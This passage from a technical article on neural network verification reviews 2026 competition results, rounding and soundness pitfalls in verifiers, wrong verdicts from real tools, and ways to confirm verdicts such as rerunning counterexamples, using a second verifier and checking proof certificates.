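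The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gives small benchmarks the same weight as large ones. On the main track's 24 benchmarks, α-β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 and Vibecheck 2,278.6. PyRAT followed with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5.

The solved percentages for the individual benchmarks imply a total of 3,373 instances. SafeNLP accounts for 1,080 of them, so the last column excludes it.

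| Tool | Solved | Wrong | Undecided | Share solved | Share solved without safeNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 208 | 93.8% | 90.9% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 265 | 92.1% | 88.4% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 694 | 79.4% | 71.2% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 642 | 78.2% | 73.0% |

The undecided column includes instances that a tool didn't attempt. NeuralSAT, for example, has no results on two of the benchmarks.

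α-β-CROWN solved every instance on 13 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and a network with 138 million parameters. Of its 208 undecided instances, 190 come from five image benchmarks: 77 from the vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from CORA, 23 from TinyImageNet and 22 from the certified-training networks described above. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which problems stay open. Some properties of the largest network change only a single pixel, which leaves a far smaller region to cover than a change to every pixel.

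These shares depend heavily on how the designers chose the instances. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple CROWN-like method could already verify and set a 100-second time limit. For the certified-training benchmark, they deliberately took 18 of the 60 instances from runs that had timed out after 1,000 seconds. A developer with an ordinary network could see far fewer unknowns, or far more if the network is large and was not trained with verification in mind.

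## Checking a verdict before relying on it

A "violated" verdict takes seconds to check, provided the tool saved its counterexample. Some verifiers don't return one by default, as König notes, so the user may have to switch this on. The check has three steps:

1. Convert the input to the number format that the network uses, and confirm that every coordinate lies in the region.
2. Run the original network file on that input, ignoring any output values that the tool saved.
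3. Test the property on the new output.

If a step fails, the verdict becomes "unknown", because a bad counterexample is no evidence that the property holds.

Rounding can move an input at the edge of the region outside it. For example, if an input may go up to 0.1, the nearest 32-bit number to that limit is about 0.1000000015, which is just outside. Moving to the next smaller 32-bit number fixes this if the network still violates the property when it is run again on the changed input.

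### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

The organisers discard the outputs in the submitted files, as Kaulen and colleagues did in 2025, because some tools leave them out or give values that the network doesn't produce. In 2026 they ran every submitted input through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. Under the new rule, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must meet the specification exactly. If the output also meets it exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool that answered "holds". If the output meets it only within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, since two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same input, but the counterexample can't refute a "holds" answer from another tool.

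Earlier competitions applied a tolerance to the constraints themselves, which changes the property being checked. On the toy network, the property y > −4.00005 is true because the minimum is −4. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the corner (2, 2) would still pass as a counterexample, because its output of −4 is close enough to the threshold. So would (2.00005, 2.00005), which lies just outside the square and has an output of −4.0001. One tool could prove the property while another submitted either point as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

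Under the 2026 rule, the organisers reject the point outside the square. The corner still earns points, so two contradictory answers can both score, but the corner no longer proves that the property is false.

Ladner and colleagues concede that their reference run also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the threshold could be classified differently on another machine. To resolve such a case, a user can evaluate a ReLU network in exact fractions, because its stored weights are all fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. This settles the question for the mathematical function, but the answer for the deployed network depends on the output of the deployed software.

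### How rounding can spoil a proof

A "holds" verdict is harder to check than a "violated" one, because no single run of the network can confirm it. A bug in the verifier or rounding errors can make it wrong.

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and a 64-bit one about sixteen. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the final result. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot give the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, which does not equal 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) when computed in floating point.

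A small, extreme example shows how rounding can invalidate a proof. The network has one input x, from 1 to 3. A ReLU receives x + 100,000,000, and the output layer subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, the output f is x. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so x + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000 and the 32-bit network outputs 0 for every input.

| Property | In exact arithmetic | On the 32-bit network | Exact verifier | Ordinary 32-bit verifier |
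|---|---|---|---|---|
| f > 0.5 | true | false | holds | violated |
| f < 0.5 | false | true | violated | holds |

In the first row, the exact verifier's proof is correct, but the deployed network violates the property on every input. In the second row, the 32-bit verifier computes an output range of 0 to 0, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin, but the true minimum is −2.5. Its "holds" verdict is wrong for the mathematical function and for the same network deployed with 64-bit numbers.

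Real networks rarely contain such large numbers, and their rounding errors are much smaller. When a 32-bit program adds up n products, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this limit is about 0.018. The error is usually far smaller because the roundings partly cancel. A computed bound of 1 on the margin is therefore probably safe on a network like this, but a bound of 0.000001 proves very little without an analysis of the rounding.

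In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's verdict wrong in practice. They found inputs that broke robustness claims made by a complete verifier, and they constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong answers.

### Wrong verdicts from real tools

A false "holds" can go unnoticed if nobody knows the answer in advance and no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported "holds" for every instance of a benchmark of small vision transformers, and no entrant found a violation. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

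The same benchmark returned in 2026, and ACT answered "holds" on every instance. Nobody has shown any of these answers to be wrong, but up to 77 have no support from another tool, and the Marabou case is a good reason not to treat them as settled.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether verifiers wrongly answer "holds" when a counterexample exists. They trained 26 networks of varied design to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual attacks everywhere else. They then removed every instance on which a stronger attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. The benchmark also contains instances without planted counterexamples, so a developer can't pass by assuming that every property is false. A verifier that answers "holds" on an instance with a hidden counterexample has a bug, even if no other tool can find the violation. The benchmark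 exposed bugs in α-β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, since a verifier could have a bug that these networks don't trigger.

Ladner and colleagues list the incorrect results on the main track of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
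| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α-β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five entrants had none. These numbers combine false answers with "violated" answers that lacked a valid counterexample, which is a very different failure. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. Agate was penalised on 46 instances of the ACAS Xu benchmark, in which other tools found 47 violations, so most of its "violated" answers there were probably right despite the invalid counterexamples.

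α-β-CROWN's single error was probably of this kind too. No other tool solved that instance, so nobody had a counterexample with which to refute a "holds". The most likely explanation is that α-β-CROWN answered "violated" and its counterexample failed the check.

A verifier's proof stage can also be faulty even if its competition record is good. α-β-CROWN made no mistakes on the SAT ReLU benchmark in 2025. Tsao and Talbot took nine instances from this benchmark, whose designer knew the correct answers in advance. They switched off the initial search for counterexamples, so that the tools had to rely on their solving methods, and gave each run five minutes.

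| Verifier | Correct | Wrong "holds" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α-β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

JET is Tsao and Talbot's own solver. In normal use, the first search would probably have found the counterexamples on the instances that α-β-CROWN and PyRAT got wrong, so the faulty proofs would not have run.

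Nine instances are too few to estimate an error rate, and these are unusually sensitive. A violation in SAT ReLU requires the second output to be at most 0, and that output is never below 0. The smallest margin on a violated instance is therefore exactly 0, so even a tiny upward error in a lower bound produces a false "holds". Tsao and Talbot attribute the failures to rounding, but a program that wrongly drops regions whose bound equals 0 would fail in the same way, and their test doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

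They also compared the optimiser Gurobi, which several verifiers use, with a rigorous interval solver on a system of six equations. For three of the six variables, Gurobi's solution lay outside the interval solver's guaranteed range. This shows that Gurobi gives no guarantee, but the differences were only about 10⁻¹⁴, so the comparison gives little evidence of how often they would change a verdict.

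Even when its rounding and bounding are sound, a verifier can prove the wrong property if it parses the query incorrectly. Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB query language had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files.

Another easy mistake is mishandling NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a program that keeps a region only if its bound L ≤ 0 will drop, without a proof, any region whose bound is NaN. Dropping a region only if L > 0 avoids this, because the program then keeps the region.

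### Rounding outwards

With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact one despite errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. In the network with the large numbers, the computed range is then 100,000,000 to 100,000,008 for the ReLU's input and 0 to 8 for the network's output. This output range contains the true outputs, from 1 to 3, so the verifier can no longer prove the false claim that f < 0.5.

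Rounding outwards makes the ranges wider, and it is slow on ordinary processors (CPUs) because the program keeps switching the rounding mode. It is also hard to do on graphics processors (GPUs). PyTorch, the library behind many verifiers, can't control rounding on GPUs, so PyRAT guarantees its results against rounding errors only on the CPU. With this protection, PyRAT solved one of the nine instances in Tsao and Talbot's test. The GPU version solved the same instance, and its only other answers were two wrong ones, so the protection lost no correct verdicts in this test. JET rounds outwards on a GPU, but it proved none of the true properties in the test within the time limit.

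Even with outward rounding, a verifier's bounds may not hold for the deployed network, which may add numbers in a different order. Suppose one layer adds x, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, where x is between 1 and 3. A verifier that adds the two large numbers first gets the exact range, 1 to 3. If the deployed software adds x to 100,000,000 first in single precision, the sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the layer outputs 0.

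In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound the output that the deployed software computes. They built networks whose behaviour depends on details such as the precision and order of operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

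An engineer can extend a proof to the deployed network by requiring a larger margin. The error formula above is valid for any order of addition, so the engineer can bound the rounding error in each layer, work out how much the later layers could amplify it, and require the proved margin to exceed the total. For the network with the large numbers, the total would be about 6, so the engineer would correctly reject a proof of f > 0.5. On deep networks, this worst-case total can become too large to be useful.

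### Comparing bounds with actual runs

A fast way to test a verifier for bugs is to run the network on sample inputs from a region and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. If a value falls outside its bounds by more than rounding could explain, the bounds are wrong. This test can find such an error even when the property is true and the verdict happens to be right. ACT includes a check of this kind.

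Like any sampling, this test can't show that the bounds are correct. It also misses mistakes outside the bounding step, such as a region the program dropped from the queue by accident. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic makes the test more sensitive. In the earlier example, the 32-bit verifier's range is 0 to 0, but a 64-bit run at x = 2 outputs 2, which is outside that range.

### Asking a second verifier

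König notes that even leading verifiers sometimes disagree about the same instance. If one tool returns "holds" and another "violated", rerunning the counterexample through the network shows which is correct. If both return "holds", their agreement is stronger evidence when the tools have little in common.

Many verifiers share software. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library inside α-β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could make both tools wrong. α-β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all use Gurobi for at least some problems. PyRAT and NNV represent sets of outputs differently from α-β-CROWN, so either is a better choice for checking its verdicts. The second tool also needs to parse the query file independently, since a shared translation step could pass the same wrong property to both.

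Confirming a proof with a second verifier takes at least one more run, and often a harder one. On the main track in 2026, α-β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and PyRAT 1,586, so a user who required proofs from both would have to treat at least 396 of α-β-CROWN's proofs as unconfirmed.

### Proof certificates

A certificate is a file that lets a separate, simpler program confirm a "holds" verdict without trusting the verifier. For a branch-and-bound proof, it has to contain the search tree, and the checker has to confirm several things:

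- The root of the tree is the whole input region, and the network and property match the original files.
- At every split, the parts cover the region. For an input split, one part has x_i ≤ c and the other x_i ≥ c, with exactly the same c. For a ReLU split, the parts are z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 for the same ReLU.
- Every leaf has a proof that its margin is positive. If that proof uses a bound on a hidden ReLU, or a cut or lemma from elsewhere in the search, the certificate must prove that too.

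The toy property y > −5 has a certificate with one split, on the sign of x1 + x2. In the leaf where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the second ReLU is off and y = −x1 − x2. A counterexample there would have to satisfy

x1 ≤ 2,  x2 ≤ 2,  −x1 − x2 ≤ −5.

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The other leaf works the same way with the signs reversed. The certificate only has to store a multiplier for each inequality, to be applied before adding, and here every multiplier is 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities like this one has no solution.

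Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which the checker can do in exact fractions. The proof can still work if the multipliers are slightly wrong. If the verifier stores 0.999 as the multiplier for the third inequality, the sum becomes 0.001(x1 + x2) ≤ −0.995. The left side can't go below −0.004 on the square, so the contradiction remains. A verifier can therefore search in fast, inexact arithmetic, as long as the checker tests the result exactly.

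Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced a proof in almost all cases with little extra work. Later work covers verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. The certificates for these verifiers combine a proof for the simpler network with a proof that the result carries over to the original. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs.

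The main drawbacks of proofs are their size and the limited number of tools they cover. A tree with 500,000 regions, roughly the average for β-CROWN on the Base network, has about 250,000 leaves. Storing one 4-byte multiplier for each of the network's 3,172 ReLUs at every leaf would take about 3.2 gigabytes, and calculating with exact fractions is much slower than ordinary arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production works only for the verifier it was built into, so it can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for every "unsat" answer as a long-term goal for the competition.

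If certificates become routine, how a verifier was written will matter much less. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it had no incorrect results in the 2026 competition. That is better evidence than most tools have, but a user still has to trust the code. With a certificate, the user has to trust only the checker, which can be short enough for a person to read. A certificate in exact arithmetic still does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

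### A checklist for accepting a verdict

For a "violated" verdict, rerunning the counterexample is usually enough. For a "holds" verdict, ask for a certificate if the tool can produce one, and otherwise for agreement from an unrelated verifier. Either way, these details determine what the verdict covers:

| Item | What to confirm |
|---|---|
| Network file | The verified file is the one in use, down to the last weight. A checksum settles this. Any conversion, compression or retraining afterwards needs a new verdict. |
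| Region | The limits use the same units and scaling as the network's inputs, and they include every situation that the claim is meant to cover. |
| Property | The query describes a violation, with AND, OR and strict inequalities the right way round. Running a few inputs with known answers through the query will catch most reversals. |
| Tolerance | The tool drops a region only when its bound is above 0. For a counterexample, the input lies exactly in the region, and the size of the violation is on record. |
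| Arithmetic | The report gives the precision, the hardware and the rounding method. The smallest proved margin exceeds the rounding error that the deployed software could introduce. |
| Tool version | The exact version, settings and external solver are on record, so that someone else can repeat the run and look up bugs found since. |
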